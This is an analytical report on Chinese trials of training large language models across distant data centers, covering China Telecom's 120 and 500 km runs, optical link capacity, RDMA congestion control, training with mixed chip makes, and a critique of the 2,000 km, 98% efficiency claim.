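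Their system changes how the chips combine gradients. In a "halving and doubling" exchange, chips pair off and each sends its partner half of its gradients. Each chip adds the half it receives to the half it kept, then exchanges half of the result with a new partner. Once every chip holds a small, fully summed piece of the gradients, the chips reverse the process to share all the pieces with each other.

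The order in which copies of the model exchange data with their partners greatly affects how much data crosses a long link. Suppose a run has eight copies, four at each site. If the copies exchange data with their local partners first, only small pieces remain to cross the link, and each site sends the equivalent of one full set of gradients. If they start with partners at the other site, each site sends four sets. Lei and colleagues use an optimized version of the method to control traffic inside the data center, adjust the traffic of individual servers, and prioritize critical packets.

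### 177 billion parameters over 500 kilometers

In its longer trial, China Telecom looped the signal over 500 kilometers of installed fiber between Wuqing and Yinghai, in Beijing. The two places are well under 100 kilometers apart. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* reports that the 1,024 GPUs reached 97% to 99% of single-site performance with different models and ways of exchanging data. The largest model had 177 billion parameters. The company again used both pipeline and data parallelism but did not say which one crossed the link in each test.

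This time the company disclosed the link's capacity, which was 3.2 terabits per second, carried on four wavelengths of 800 gigabits each. The network on the computing side could carry 102.4 terabits per second, 32 times as much. That would fit either 512 GPUs, half of the total, with 200-gigabit ports or all 1,024 with 100-gigabit ports, so the split between the sites is unknown.

Even at a ratio of 32 to 1, the link had ample bandwidth for a run of this size. At 2 bytes per gradient, a model with 177 billion parameters has 354 gigabytes of gradients, which take 0.9 seconds to cross a 3.2-terabit link. With 4 million tokens per step, the 1,024 chips would compute for about 10 seconds at a sustained 400 trillion FLOP per second each, or 28 seconds at 150 trillion. If none of the exchange overlapped with computation, relative efficiency would be 92% in the first case and 97% in the second.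 A pipeline would be more efficient still. With a hidden size of about 12,000, as in GPT-3, its traffic would take only a quarter of a second each way, spread over the whole step.

The reported 97% to 99% is plausible without an extraordinary network, as long as 3.2 terabits per second is reserved for 1,024 chips. The calculation also shows why the result at 500 kilometers could be better than the one at 120. Batch size, chip speed and bandwidth can easily matter more than a few hundred kilometers of fiber, and "over 95%" is only a lower bound.

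China Telecom ran the job through Xirang, its platform for managing computing resources. Xirang divides the model among the chips automatically, locates faults within seconds and restarts a run from a saved copy within minutes. The company did not report how often faults or restarts occurred, the make of chip, the batch size, the single-site speed or the duration of the run. There is again no sign of a finished model.

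### Later trials and the other operators

ZTE took part in a longer trial that linked three data centers over 600 kilometers of fiber, using 16 wavelengths each carrying 800 gigabits per second, for a total of 12.8 terabits per second. ZTE (2026) reports that 1,024 GPUs trained LLaMA2-70B, a model design from Meta, over a live network. ZTE does not name the operator or the chips, or give a relative efficiency. It does report a problem with delay, which had become a key factor in how efficiently the GPUs worked.

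| | 120 km | 500 km | 600 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | China Telecom | China Telecom | Undisclosed |
| Model | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 177 billion parameters | LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters |
| GPUs | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Make of chip | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Data centers | 2 | At least 2 | 3 |
| Chips per site | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Parallelism | Pipeline and data | Pipeline and data | Undisclosed |
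| Link capacity | Undisclosed | 3.2 Tbit/s | 12.8 Tbit/s |
| Relative efficiency | Over 95% | 97% to 99% | Undisclosed |
| Duration | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

A smaller model is more sensitive to delay because its steps are shorter, which may explain why ZTE's finding seems to conflict with China Telecom's high percentages. At 4 million tokens per step and 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip, each step of the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 4 seconds of computation. If each of 50 microbatches waits for one round trip of 6 milliseconds, the step grows by 0.3 seconds, or 7%. The same kind of wait over 500 kilometers adds about 2% to the larger model's 10-second step. Better scheduling could hide some of these waits for both models.

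ZTE also evaluated hollow-core fiber, in which light travels through air instead of glass. This reduces the delay from about 5 microseconds per kilometer to 3.46, according to a white paper on AI computing networks by 黄, 汪 and colleagues from Purple Mountain Laboratories and its partners. Over 600 kilometers, a round trip would take 4.2 milliseconds instead of 6. However, operators would have to lay new cable, and China Telecom's hollow-core field link between two sites in Hangzhou was only 20 kilometers long.

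University researchers have been more open about hardware. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) tested pipeline parallelism between data centers on Huawei's Ascend chips, over an optical network designed to carry RDMA without loss. Overlapping communication with computation reduced the share of time that chips sat idle by up to 78.91%. This reduction is relative, so it could mean a fall from 50% to about 11%, or from 10% to about 2%.

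China Mobile's published work focuses more on large single clusters. *中国移动云智算新一代网络基础设施白皮书* (徐, 范 and 姚, 2025), a white paper from the operator's cloud division, proposes concentrating model training and distributing inference. Its training network design connects up to 60,000 GPUs in one basic unit, with room to grow to a million. The paper describes carrying training traffic as a purpose of the operator's long-distance optical network but gives no trial result for it.

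*First Real-time 448Tb/s 7×70.76-km Field Trial* (Chang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which China Mobile, Huawei and others sent 448 terabits per second through an installed cable with seven-core fiber. The test shows how much data a future cable could carry. It didn't involve training a model, so it provides no relative efficiency to compare with China Telecom's.

According to 黄 and colleagues, China Unicom joined China Telecom, CAICT and Purple Mountain Laboratories in 2023 to start international standards work on AI computing networks. That work covers what such networks should do. Neither it nor China Mobile's transmission test provides a training speed. Operators have also provided links for other organizations' training runs, including one over 1,500 kilometers that used different makes of chip.

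### How much data one fiber carries

An optical fiber can carry many wavelengths, or colors, of light at once, each with its own stream of data. This technique is called wavelength-division multiplexing. A transponder turns the data from switches into light of one precise wavelength. Optical filters combine the wavelengths in a single fiber, amplifiers boost them along the way, and filters at the far end separate them. Links normally use a pair of fibers, one for each direction.

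The transponders in the China Mobile test send 800 gigabits per second on each wavelength. They change the light 140 billion times per second, and each change, or symbol, takes one of 16 combinations of strength and phase, which encodes 4 bits. Light has two polarizations that carry separate data, so the two together carry up to 8 bits at a time, for a raw rate of 1,120 gigabits per second. The transponders use part of this rate for error correction and lose part by sending weaker symbols more often than strong ones, which extends the range.

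Total capacity depends on how many wavelengths fit into the range of light that amplifiers can handle. The C band, around 1,550 nanometers, is the usual choice because glass fiber absorbs little light there. The L band has slightly longer wavelengths and needs its own amplifiers. China Telecom and a state-owned equipment group described 800-gigabit links that use 6 terahertz of each band in *Field trial results about C6T+L6T 800G DWDM applications* (2024), a submission to ITU-T, the international telecom standards body.

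Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom and ZTE claim C+L band WDM first* reports a trial that filled those 12 terahertz with 80 wavelengths, each carrying 800 gigabits per second in 150 gigahertz of spectrum. Together they carried 64 terabits per second in each direction over one fiber pair. Each of the seven cores in China Mobile's cable also carried 64 terabits per second. The link in the 500-kilometer training trial used a twentieth of this capacity.

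Shorter links can carry more data per wavelength. *China Telecom with ZTE demo single-wavelength 1.2T bps hollow-core fiber transmission system* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2024) describes the Hangzhou link, which carried just over 100 terabits per second in one direction. It used 41 wavelengths in the C band at 1.2 terabits per second each and 64 in the L band at 800 gigabits per second each.

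The approach appeals to operators largely because the fiber is already in the ground. The 120-kilometer training trial ran on G.652, the standard type. Adding wavelengths to such a cable requires new transponders and possibly new amplifiers, but no digging. But the upgrade to 800 gigabits is still recent on long routes. Chinese operators began building and testing 400-gigabit backbone links in 2023, according to Zhang Haiyi in *Optical Network Technologies and Standards*.

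### Keeping RDMA lossless over distance

A fast optical link can still lose packets if a switch at either end receives data faster than it can pass it on. This is likely in training, because many chips start sending at once. 朱 and colleagues calculate that 10,000 chips with 200-gigabit ports can produce a burst of 2,000 terabits per second. They estimate that a packet loss of 0.1% halves the throughput of RDMA. The exact reduction depends on the distance and the equipment, but operators have to prevent or contain congestion.

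Over long distances, the pause signals that data centers use against packet loss require a large buffer (a switch's memory for waiting packets). The switch needs room for everything that arrives during the round trip after it tells the sender to stop. It also needs a stock of packets below the level that triggers the signal. After the switch tells the sender to resume, another round trip passes before new data arrives, and the switch would otherwise run out of packets to forward. 黄 and colleagues therefore calculate the minimum buffer for ordinary pause control as

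buffer ≈ 2 × bandwidth × round-trip time

At 5 microseconds per kilometer, one 800-gigabit wavelength needs the following:

| Fiber length | Round trip | Data sent in one round trip | Minimum buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km | 1.2 ms | 120 MB | 240 MB |
| 500 km | 5 ms | 500 MB | 1 GB |
| 2,000 km | 20 ms | 2 GB | 4 GB |

These requirements are why 朱 and colleagues ask for gigabytes of buffer per port. Large buffers help prevent data loss, but the chips wait longer for the data when the buffers fill. A full 1-gigabyte buffer takes 10 milliseconds to empty at 800 gigabits per second, four times as long as light takes to travel through 500 kilometers of fiber.

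A more refined method can halve the buffer. The switch checks its queue at intervals much shorter than the light's travel time, calculates how long the sender should stop during the next interval, and sends a pause of that length. 黄 and colleagues compare this to tapping the brakes. Because the sender slows down in many small steps, the switch no longer needs to keep the second round trip's worth of packets in reserve.

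Ordinary pause control also stops too much traffic. It divides a link into eight priority classes and pauses a whole class, so one congested stream can hold up unrelated streams in the same class, which on an operator's network may belong to other customers. 朱 and colleagues propose giving each RDMA stream its own queue and sending a pause signal only for the stream whose queue is too long. Each device passes the signal back toward the source, and a gateway at the data center translates it into ordinary pause control. This is feasible because an AI cluster has fewer than 10,000 streams by 黄 and colleagues' estimate, compared with more than 100,000 in an ordinary cloud data center.

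Having few streams makes it harder to spread the load. Switches usually choose a path for each stream with a hash, a calculation that turns the stream's addresses and port numbers into an effectively random choice. With thousands of small streams, the paths fill up about evenly. But if the hash assigns four large streams to four wavelengths, there is only a 9% chance that each gets its own. Otherwise, at least two share a wavelength while another is unused.

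朱 and colleagues propose splitting large streams by also reading the RDMA header's queue pair number, which identifies a connection between two programs. The switch can then send the smaller streams over different paths, while a central controller monitors the whole network and keeps them apart. They aim to use over 90% of each link's capacity.

Inside a data center, a switch can distribute individual packets over all available paths. China Mobile's FARE protocol does this, and 徐 and colleagues report that it uses more than 95% of the bandwidth. This method works badly over long distances. If one route is 10 kilometers longer than another, its packets arrive 50 microseconds later. On a 200-gigabit connection, about 300 packets of 4 kilobytes can overtake them in that time, and the receiving network card has to put the packets back in order. 黄 and colleagues therefore recommend keeping each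 stream on a single route over wide areas.

If each site combines its gradients before sending them, an operator can build the link between sites with a quarter to a thirty-second of the computing side's capacity. Buffers absorb the remaining bursts, and small control messages go ahead of bulk data because many chips can be left waiting for them. At 32 to 1, the 10,000-chip site with its burst of 2,000 terabits would need a link of 62.5 terabits per second, almost all of a fiber pair with 80 wavelengths.

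Engineers have not agreed on one best design. The gateways that resend lost packets locally accept some loss and repair it quickly, while flow control tries to avoid it. For training over optical networks, *MatchRDMA* (2026) proposes dividing the long connection into segments and matching their sending rates. The IETF's *Distributed AIDC Network Framework* (2024), a draft for a lossless network between AI data centers, was an early step toward common rules. Until such rules exist, an operator will probably find it easiest to buy the equipment at both ends from the same manufacturer.

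### How commercial are the trials?

China Telecom called the 500-kilometer run both a "pilot commercial deployment" and a field trial in the same announcement. It named no paying customer, price, contract or period of service. Lei and colleagues call their 120-kilometer system the first production deployment of cross-site training. "Production" may mean only that the chips and the network were in regular operation. That is more than a laboratory test, but it does not make cross-site training a product.

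According to the white paper from China Telecom and Huawei, the two companies were still testing their metropolitan computing network in Shanghai, Zhejiang, Guangdong and Anhui in August 2025. They were also gradually introducing a trial commercial service for 友好用户, or "friendly users". These customers typically agree to try an unfinished service and tolerate its faults.

Most of the operators' trials tested something other than training one model across data centers. The white paper lists live tests of fast data uploads, inference distributed over 100 kilometers, and training with the chips in one place and the customer's data in another. A hospital or carmaker might want the last of these to keep sensitive files on its own premises. All the chips can still be in one data center, in which case no gradients or activations travel between sites. For cross-site training itself, the white paper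 sets a goal of a loss of less than 5% over 100 to 500 kilometers.

The two trials meet this goal, but the distance would only be enough to connect data centers in neighboring cities, such as Beijing and Tianjin. The operator's two public training centers in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou are well over 1,000 kilometers apart.

The bandwidth available to customers is another limit. The white paper describes flexible connections of 100 megabits to 100 gigabits per second, which a company could order within minutes to upload data. At the top speed, exchanging the gradients of the 177-billion-parameter model would take 28 seconds per step, compared with 0.9 seconds in the trial. Cross-site training would need a separate service with 400- or 800-gigabit links. China Telecom has proposed setting up and releasing whole wavelengths within minutes, which would suit large file transfers, but a training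 run would occupy its wavelengths for weeks.

China Telecom used one site to train its own language models. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes moving training from a cluster of 640 Nvidia A100 chips to the operator's Shanghai computing center, where servers hold eight accelerators connected by HCCS, Huawei's link between chips. This shows that the operator did not need cross-site training for its own main models, but not that it rejected the method, because some of the work may have taken place before the long-distance trials.

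The optical equipment, by contrast, is clearly commercial. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro* reports that demand in 2026 far exceeded supply and that major vendors were quoting delivery dates as late as 2028. American companies use the word "commercial" just as freely for complete systems. According to StorageReview's *WhiteFiber’s Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster*, the network supplier DriveNets described a link between two Nvidia H200 clusters 52 miles apart as the industry's first commercial link of its kind. That link has about 35 times the capacity of the one in China Telecom's 500-kilometer trial.

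## Training across sites with different makes of chip

China Telecom's trials don't show what happens when the linked data centers use different makes of chip. Anyone who pools China's domestic accelerators will probably have to combine makes. These differ in speed and memory, and each manufacturer writes software mainly for its own chips.

### The 2024 claim

In September 2024 Patrick Moorhead, an American technology analyst, wrote on X that China was the first country to train a single generative AI model across multiple data centers. Windows Central's *China is "the first to train a single generative AI model"* reports that his source was "a very large company" and that a non-disclosure agreement covered the conversation. The coverage doesn't identify the company, the model, the data centers or the chips.

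News reports also turned this into a claim about mixed chips. The part of the post that Windows Central quotes mentions "lower-performing hardware" but not different makes of chip. In *China makes AI breakthrough, reportedly trains generative AI model*, Morales connects the post with other Chinese work on combining chips such as Nvidia's A100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B in one cluster. He adds that such mixing had caused large drops in efficiency in the past.

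No public source appears to confirm what Moorhead heard. Later Chinese runs show that such training is possible, but nobody has identified one of them as the run he meant. The word "first" is doubtful in any case, because Google had reported in December 2023 that it trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers.

### From Shanghai to Jinan

The best-known Chinese training run with mixed chips comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. In July 2025 it announced that DeepLink, its software for combining different makes of chip, could train one large model in data centers more than 1,000 kilometers apart. PANews' *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory releases ultra-large-scale cross-domain mixed training technology solution* (2025), relaying a Xinhua Finance report, gives the example of a 1,500-kilometer connection between Shanghai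 and Jinan.

The two cities are about 730 kilometers apart in a straight line, so 1,500 kilometers is presumably the length of the fiber route. A route that long gives a one-way delay of about 7 milliseconds, three times the delay in China Telecom's 500-kilometer trial.

The announcement is even shorter than China Telecom's. It describes the training as stable over long periods and the models as having "hundreds of billions" of parameters, probably a translation of 千亿, which means on the order of 100 billion. It doesn't give the makes or number of chips, the division of work between the cities, the link's capacity, the duration or the relative efficiency. It mentions mixed training in Beijing, Shanghai, Guizhou and elsewhere, but doesn't make clear whether one model was trained in all of these places at once.

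The announcement lists China Unicom and China Telecom as companies whose computing platforms include DeepLink, but it is unclear what either contributed to the Shanghai–Jinan run. The laboratory has since used the DeepLink name for other things, including a scientific computing platform it launched in March 2026. 刘 describes the platform as offering unified scheduling across supercomputing and AI centers, which sounds more like job scheduling than one large training run.

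### Dividing the layers

Two technical papers from the laboratory are much more informative. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how to train one model on a "hyper-heterogeneous" cluster, in which the chips differ without any clear pattern. Older work on mixed clusters usually combined several generations of Nvidia chips, which ran the same software, and the newer chip was better in every respect. Among Chinese chips, one make may have 96 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of 182 trillion FLOP per second, while another has only 32 gigabytes but a peak of 512 trillion.

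Tang and colleagues connect different makes of chip with pipeline parallelism. Each stage of the pipeline contains only one make, so the heavy traffic of tensor parallelism and the gradient exchange stay among identical chips. Only activations and their gradients pass from one make to another. This arrangement would also suit separate data centers, because the pipeline could be split between sites at the point where the make changes.

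The next step is to decide how many layers each make of chip should get. Suppose a 60-layer model is trained on two equal groups of chips. The fast group needs 1 millisecond per layer for the forward and backward passes of one microbatch, and the slow group needs 2. The table below assumes 100 microbatches per step and no communication time.

| Division | Fast group | Slow group | Time per step |
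|---|---|---|---|
| Fast group alone | 60 layers, 60 ms | None | 6.00 s |
| Equal | 30 layers, 30 ms | 30 layers, 60 ms | 6.03 s |
| Proportional to speed | 40 layers, 40 ms | 20 layers, 40 ms | 4.04 s |

With an equal division, the fast group finishes each microbatch in 30 milliseconds and then waits another 30 for the slow group, so the run is no faster than it would be with the fast chips alone. With a proportional division, both groups work for 40 milliseconds, and the run is almost 50% faster than with the fast chips alone.

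With data parallelism, the fast group would get two thirds of the batch instead of two thirds of the layers.

Peak speeds from a data sheet are a poor guide to the right division, so the laboratory's software first times a single layer on each make. It measures the forward pass, the backward pass and the parameter update, along with the memory they use. It then tries many layouts and estimates the length of a step for each. Leaving out the parameter update, the estimate is

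step time ≈ the largest value, over all stages, of (microbatches × that stage's time + the sum of the other stages' times)

The first term is usually the largest, which is why the slowest stage matters so much. For 1,024 chips of four makes, the search took about 5 seconds on one processor. Tang and colleagues mention an earlier planner that needed 10 minutes for 64 chips of two types.

*HAPT* (2025) describes a planner for mixed clusters that also accounts for the link between clusters, rescheduling microbatches to suit the network. The paper reports gains of 1.3 to 1.6 times.

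### Fitting the model into memory

The fastest way to divide the model among the chips may not fit in their memory. Early stages of a pipeline need the most memory because they hold their activations the longest. Tang and colleagues therefore order the makes of chip from most memory to least, even if that puts slow chips first.

A chip that still runs out of memory can discard its activations after the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. This is called recomputation, and it adds about a third to the chip's work because it repeats the forward pass. If the fast group in the example had to do this, it would take 1.33 milliseconds per layer, and the best division would become 36 layers for the fast group and 24 for the slow one. Each microbatch would then take 48 milliseconds instead of 40.

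### Connecting the chips and matching their results

Chips normally exchange data through a communication library from their manufacturer, such as Nvidia's NCCL. The libraries of different manufacturers don't work together, so the laboratory wrote DiComm, a library that offers the same commands on every make of chip.

DiComm can move data in two ways. The more widely compatible method sends it through the server's main memory and CPU, as in the system built by 周 and colleagues. The other uses RDMA to write directly from one accelerator's memory into another's. In the laboratory's tests, the direct method reduced the delay between accelerators of different makes by a factor of about 10 on average.

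The effect on a whole training step was much smaller. With 1,408 chips of two makes, replacing direct RDMA with ordinary TCP made each step 10% longer, while replacing the adapted pipeline with a uniform one made it 26% longer. Dividing the work well therefore mattered more than having the fastest connection between the two makes of chip, at least on a data-center network.

Another piece of software, DiTorch, lets different makes of chip use a common version of PyTorch, the most widely used framework for AI training. It also helps engineers check that different chips calculate nearly the same results. The results don't match exactly, because computers round numbers and each make may add them in a different order. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 twice to 256 therefore gives 256, but adding the two ones together first gives 258. Chips usually add at higher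 precision than this, which reduces the errors but doesn't remove them.

Small rounding errors are normal in training, but a faulty or very imprecise operation on one make of chip could spoil the whole model. The engineers first compare individual operations and then a complete training run. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of four makes and on Nvidia's A100. The average difference in training loss, the measure of prediction error, ranged from 0.39% to 1.22%, within the laboratory's own limit of 1.5%.

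This is a useful check for serious faults, but 300 steps is a tiny part of a real training run. The average also leaves out the direction of each difference, so harmless fluctuations can give the same figure as a loss that is always slightly too high, which would be more worrying over several months.

### 1,024 chips of four makes

The laboratory's main experiment trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 256 chips of each of four unnamed makes. Before combining them, Tang and colleagues measured how fast each make's 256 chips could train the model alone. The last column below is calculated from their speeds and peak ranges, assuming 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

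| Make | Peak compared with an A100 | Memory | Tokens per chip per second | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1 times | 96 GB | 136.9 | 26% to 53% |
| B | 0.5 to 1 times | 64 GB | 143.7 | 28% to 55% |
| C | Under 0.5 times | 32 GB | 46.2 | At least 18% |
| D | 1.5 to 2 times | 32 GB | 99.5 | 10% to 13% |

The combined run reached 104.29% of the sum of these speeds. Without make D, it reached 109.03%. The paper's best result, 16.37% above the baseline, must have come from one of the larger runs with only makes A and B.

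The gain is real, but the result is above 100% partly because a shortage of memory badly slowed make D in the single-make baseline. D has the highest peak speed but so little memory that, on its own, it had to keep part of its data in the servers' main memory. In the mixed run, chips with more memory could run the early stages, leaving D with work that suited it better. A group of 1,024 D chips would have had four times as much total memory as the 256 in the baseline, and might have avoided some of the same slowdown.

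The result also depends on batch size. The single-make runs used 2 million tokens per step and the mixed run used 8 million, which kept the work per chip the same. With only 2 million tokens per step, the mixed run fell to 77.45% of the combined speed because there were too few microbatches to keep its longer pipeline busy.

At that smaller batch size, adding make D was hardly worthwhile. The other three makes together processed about 75,000 tokens per second, or 89.56% of their combined speed. Adding 256 D chips raised this by less than 10,000, although those chips could process about 25,000 on their own. An owner with several training jobs would have done better to give the D chips a separate job.

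Even the best result with four makes of chip was only about 114,000 tokens per second, roughly what 170 H100s would achieve at 40% utilization.

The chips in this experiment communicated over high-speed RDMA networks, and Tang and colleagues do not describe a long-distance link. Such a link would be easier to provide because training was slow, so it would need less bandwidth. The model has a hidden size of 8,192, so a batch of 8 million tokens sends 131 gigabytes in each direction across a pipeline boundary. A step takes about 70 seconds, so the link would carry an average of only 15 gigabits per second in each direction. Purple Mountain Laboratories did test mixed chips over a long distance, using Nvidia H20s and chips from the Chinese manufacturer Iluvatar.

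### Nine clusters for 33 days

*Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory's longest documented run, which used a different approach. The run trained a 100-billion-parameter model for 33 days on up to nine clusters, with a peak of 10,112 accelerators, and processed 2.3 trillion tokens. The model has the same number of layers and hidden size as the one in the four-make experiment.

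This may be related to the network announced in 2025, but the paper does not name any cities or give distances. It does not name the makes of chip either, but dividing each cluster's peak rate by its number of chips shows that the peak rate per chip differed considerably between clusters.

| Cluster | Chips | 16-bit peak per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (five clusters) | 1,024 each | 370 | 3 in total |
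| B | 896 | 370 | 1 |
| C | 1,472 | 224 | 4 |
| D | 448 | 512 | 2 |
| E | 2,176 | 220 | 31 |

Each cluster trained its own full copy of the model and sent its parameters to 16 CPU servers about every two hours. The servers combined the changes and returned an updated model. Because the chips in different clusters never communicated directly, the engineers did not need a library that worked across all the makes. Fast clusters didn't have to wait for slow ones, since each could send its parameters when it was ready. When several clusters sent theirs together, the servers gave more weight to those that had processed more tokens. The servers also rejected abnormally large changes.

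Exchanging data at every step would have been far too slow on this network. Sending and receiving the parameters took 2 to 5.5 minutes, depending on the cluster, while a step of 8 million tokens would take 10 seconds to compute at the run's average speed of about 800,000 tokens per second.

Exchanging parameters every two hours added little overhead. An A cluster spent 195 seconds sending parameters, 110 waiting for the servers to update them and 135 receiving the result. These 440 seconds are about 6% of two hours, which matches the overhead that Li and colleagues report. Copies that train separately for two hours may also learn less from each token than copies that stay identical, but the 6% covers only lost time.

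There is encouraging but incomplete evidence that the model learned well. The finished model scored 81.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 85.0% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The models differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the same model would have done if trained on a single cluster.

Li and colleagues made more direct comparisons with smaller models. The MMLU scores for a 1-billion-parameter model were close to 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four choices, so they are of very little use for comparison. In a more useful test with 14-billion-parameter models, the model trained with the laboratory's method scored 1 point lower on MMLU, 2 points lower on a reading test and 3 points higher on a reasoning test than the one synchronized at every step. However, all the chips in that test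 were Nvidia H800s, and the engineers added delays to imitate slower makes.

The run used many chips, but the nine clusters' combined peak speed equaled that of only about 3,300 H100s. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 2.3 trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a twentieth of what 10,000 H100s could perform in 90 days at 40% utilization. Average utilization would have been 15% if every chip had been available throughout, but it was higher because clusters joined and left during the run.

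Keeping the clusters independent also limited the damage from failures, because when one cluster failed, the others continued training. There were 41 failures in the clusters, mostly in cluster E, which was new. If each had stopped all nine clusters, recovery alone would have taken about 49 hours, or 6% of the run, not counting repeated work. This independence would be particularly useful if the clusters had different owners, since one owner could take back its chips without stopping everyone else's.

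## The 2,000-kilometer test and the claim of 98% efficiency

The best-known Chinese result in cross-site training comes from one sentence in a newspaper article. On December 3, 2025, a national research network passed its official inspection in Nanjing. Science and Technology Daily's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025) reports that pooling data centers across 2,000 kilometers can reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data center with the same total computing power.

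The article doesn't describe the test. The 98% figure probably comes from the white paper that 周 and colleagues published in August 2025, in which a training run on 24 chips reached 97.95% efficiency.

### The Future Network Test Facility

English reports call the new network either the Future Network Test Facility or CENI, the China Environment for Network Innovation. It is meant for researchers and companies to test new network technology. According to 河套网's *Future Network Testing Facility Project* (2021), the State Council listed it among 16 major science projects in February 2013, and construction began in full after a budget review in March 2020. Bork's *China tests CENI, its new data highway* describes an earlier stage that connected 13 provinces over 13,000 kilometers of fiber.

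The finished network reaches 40 cities and has more than 55,000 kilometers of optical links. Xinhua's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) adds that the network can run 128 separate networks and 4,096 service trials at the same time. The reports mention no large stock of AI chips attached to it.

In the main demonstration, engineers moved 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei in about 1.6 hours. Tom's Hardware's *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km* puts the speed at close to 100 gigabits per second over roughly 1,000 kilometers. Chinese reports say the same transfer would take 699 days on the ordinary internet, but that implies a connection of only 9.5 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections.

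In another part of the demonstration, more relevant to training, the engineers set up two 50-gigabit channels between the same places, one with reserved capacity and one without. With no competing traffic, the reserved channel carried about 50 gigabits per second and the other about 42. When the engineers added a competing stream of 50 gigabits per second, the reserved channel kept its speed and the other fell below 1 gigabit per second. Equal sharing would have left it with far more, so lost packets probably caused the drop.

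Some claims about the network are garbled. *China's 'high-speed rail for computers' will boost AI development* (Zhang, 2025) reports delays of less than 20 microseconds. Light travels only about 4 kilometers through fiber in that time, so the figure presumably refers to variation in the delay.

Liu Yunjie of Purple Mountain Laboratories, who leads the project, said that training a model with around 100 billion parameters takes more than 500,000 steps. He said each step takes about 16 seconds when the data centers communicate over the facility, and would take over 20 seconds longer with competing traffic and no reserved capacity. 500,000 steps would therefore take about 93 days over the facility, and at least 116 days longer without reserved capacity. Liu did not say that anyone had completed such a run, and the reports don't give the number of chips or the batch size.

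### How the claim grew

The newspaper's sentence has two conditions, equal computing power and a distance of 2,000 kilometers. Other outlets tended to drop both when they repeated it. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) describes a system that lets the country's top computing centers work as one, though it questions how well the network will hold up over time. Aliyeva's *China unveils largest AI supercomputer* (2025) describes the facility as the world's largest distributed computing center for AI. *Merry Christmas in China*, a community post on Futurium, a European Commission website, applies the 98% to all 55,000 kilometers of the network.

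A test between two sites does not establish any of this. Training across 40 cities would involve many more long links, and each could delay the whole run. Xinhua's English report, published two weeks after the inspection, was more cautious, repeating the 16-second figure but leaving out the 98%. Tom's Hardware noted that the claims about the network rest on controlled demonstrations.

### The white paper's test

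The August white paper is part of a series from the Future Network Development Conference in Nanjing, and much of it is about scheduling. The Jiangsu government's *Three major sci-tech achievements unveiled at 9th Future Network Development Conference* (2025) lists a scheduling system for data and computing networks among the conference's main announcements.

For most of the tests, 周 and colleagues used 24 H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. The model was an enlarged version of Mixtral 8x7B, with 70 layers and 101 billion parameters. They split it into six pipeline stages and used tensor parallelism among the four chips in each stage. They didn't use data parallelism, so only pipeline traffic crossed the long link.

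The table gives the time per step for each H20 test. Relative efficiency compares each run with the single-site run with the same batch size. The percentages for the runs with competing traffic and the slow link are calculated from the reported speeds.

| Run | Sequences per step | Seconds per step | Tokens per GPU per second | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 30 | 60.7 | 337 | Baseline |
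| 2,000 km | 30 | 68.4 | 299 | 88.75% |
| 2,000 km, communication overlapped with computation | 30 | 64.4 | 318 | 94.26% |
| 2,000 km, competing traffic | 30 | 171.1 | 120 | 35.5% |
| 2,000 km, competing traffic and deterministic control | 30 | 70.2 | 292 | 86.5% |
| 2,000 km, link limited to 400 Mbit/s | 30 | 185.3 | 111 | 32.8% |
| One site, larger batch | 128 | 210.4 | 415 | Baseline |
| 2,000 km, larger batch | 128 | 214.8 | 407 | 97.95% |

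Each sequence has 16,384 tokens, so the smaller batch contains about 0.5 million tokens and the larger one 2.1 million. The white paper gives one time for each run and no measure of how much the times varied, which matters because the differences are only a few seconds.

Unlike the telecom operators, Zhou and colleagues disclose enough to estimate the baseline's utilization. Mixtral sends each token through two of the eight experts in a layer, so the enlarged model uses roughly 28 billion of its parameters per token. At 6 FLOP per parameter, 337 tokens per second per chip amounts to 57 trillion FLOP per second, or about 38% of the H20's 16-bit peak of 148 trillion. The larger batch raises this to about 47%. The high percentage therefore isn't the result of a badly run baseline.

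The H20 is slow, however, and all 24 together have a lower peak rate than four H100s. If H100s ran the larger batch at the same utilization, a step would take about 31 seconds. The same 4.4-second delay from the long link would then reduce relative efficiency to about 88%.

### From 88.75% to 97.95%

The smaller batch goes through the pipeline as 15 microbatches of two sequences each. With Mixtral's hidden size of 4,096 and 2 bytes per value, the activations for one microbatch come to 268 megabytes. About 4 gigabytes cross the link in each direction during a step, an average of only half a gigabit per second.

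The long link added 7.7 seconds to the step, very little of it because of the speed of light. Even if the chips waited for a full round trip on every microbatch, the 15 waits of 20 milliseconds would add up to 0.3 seconds. Most of the other 7.4 seconds was probably spent sending data while the chips waited. That would mean an effective speed of roughly 4 to 9 gigabits per second, depending on how often data flowed in both directions at once. The white paper doesn't give the link's capacity in this test.

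Overlapping communication with computation reduced the added time to 3.7 seconds. The resulting efficiency of 94.26% may be slightly too high, because the single-site baseline ran without overlap and might also have been a little faster with it.

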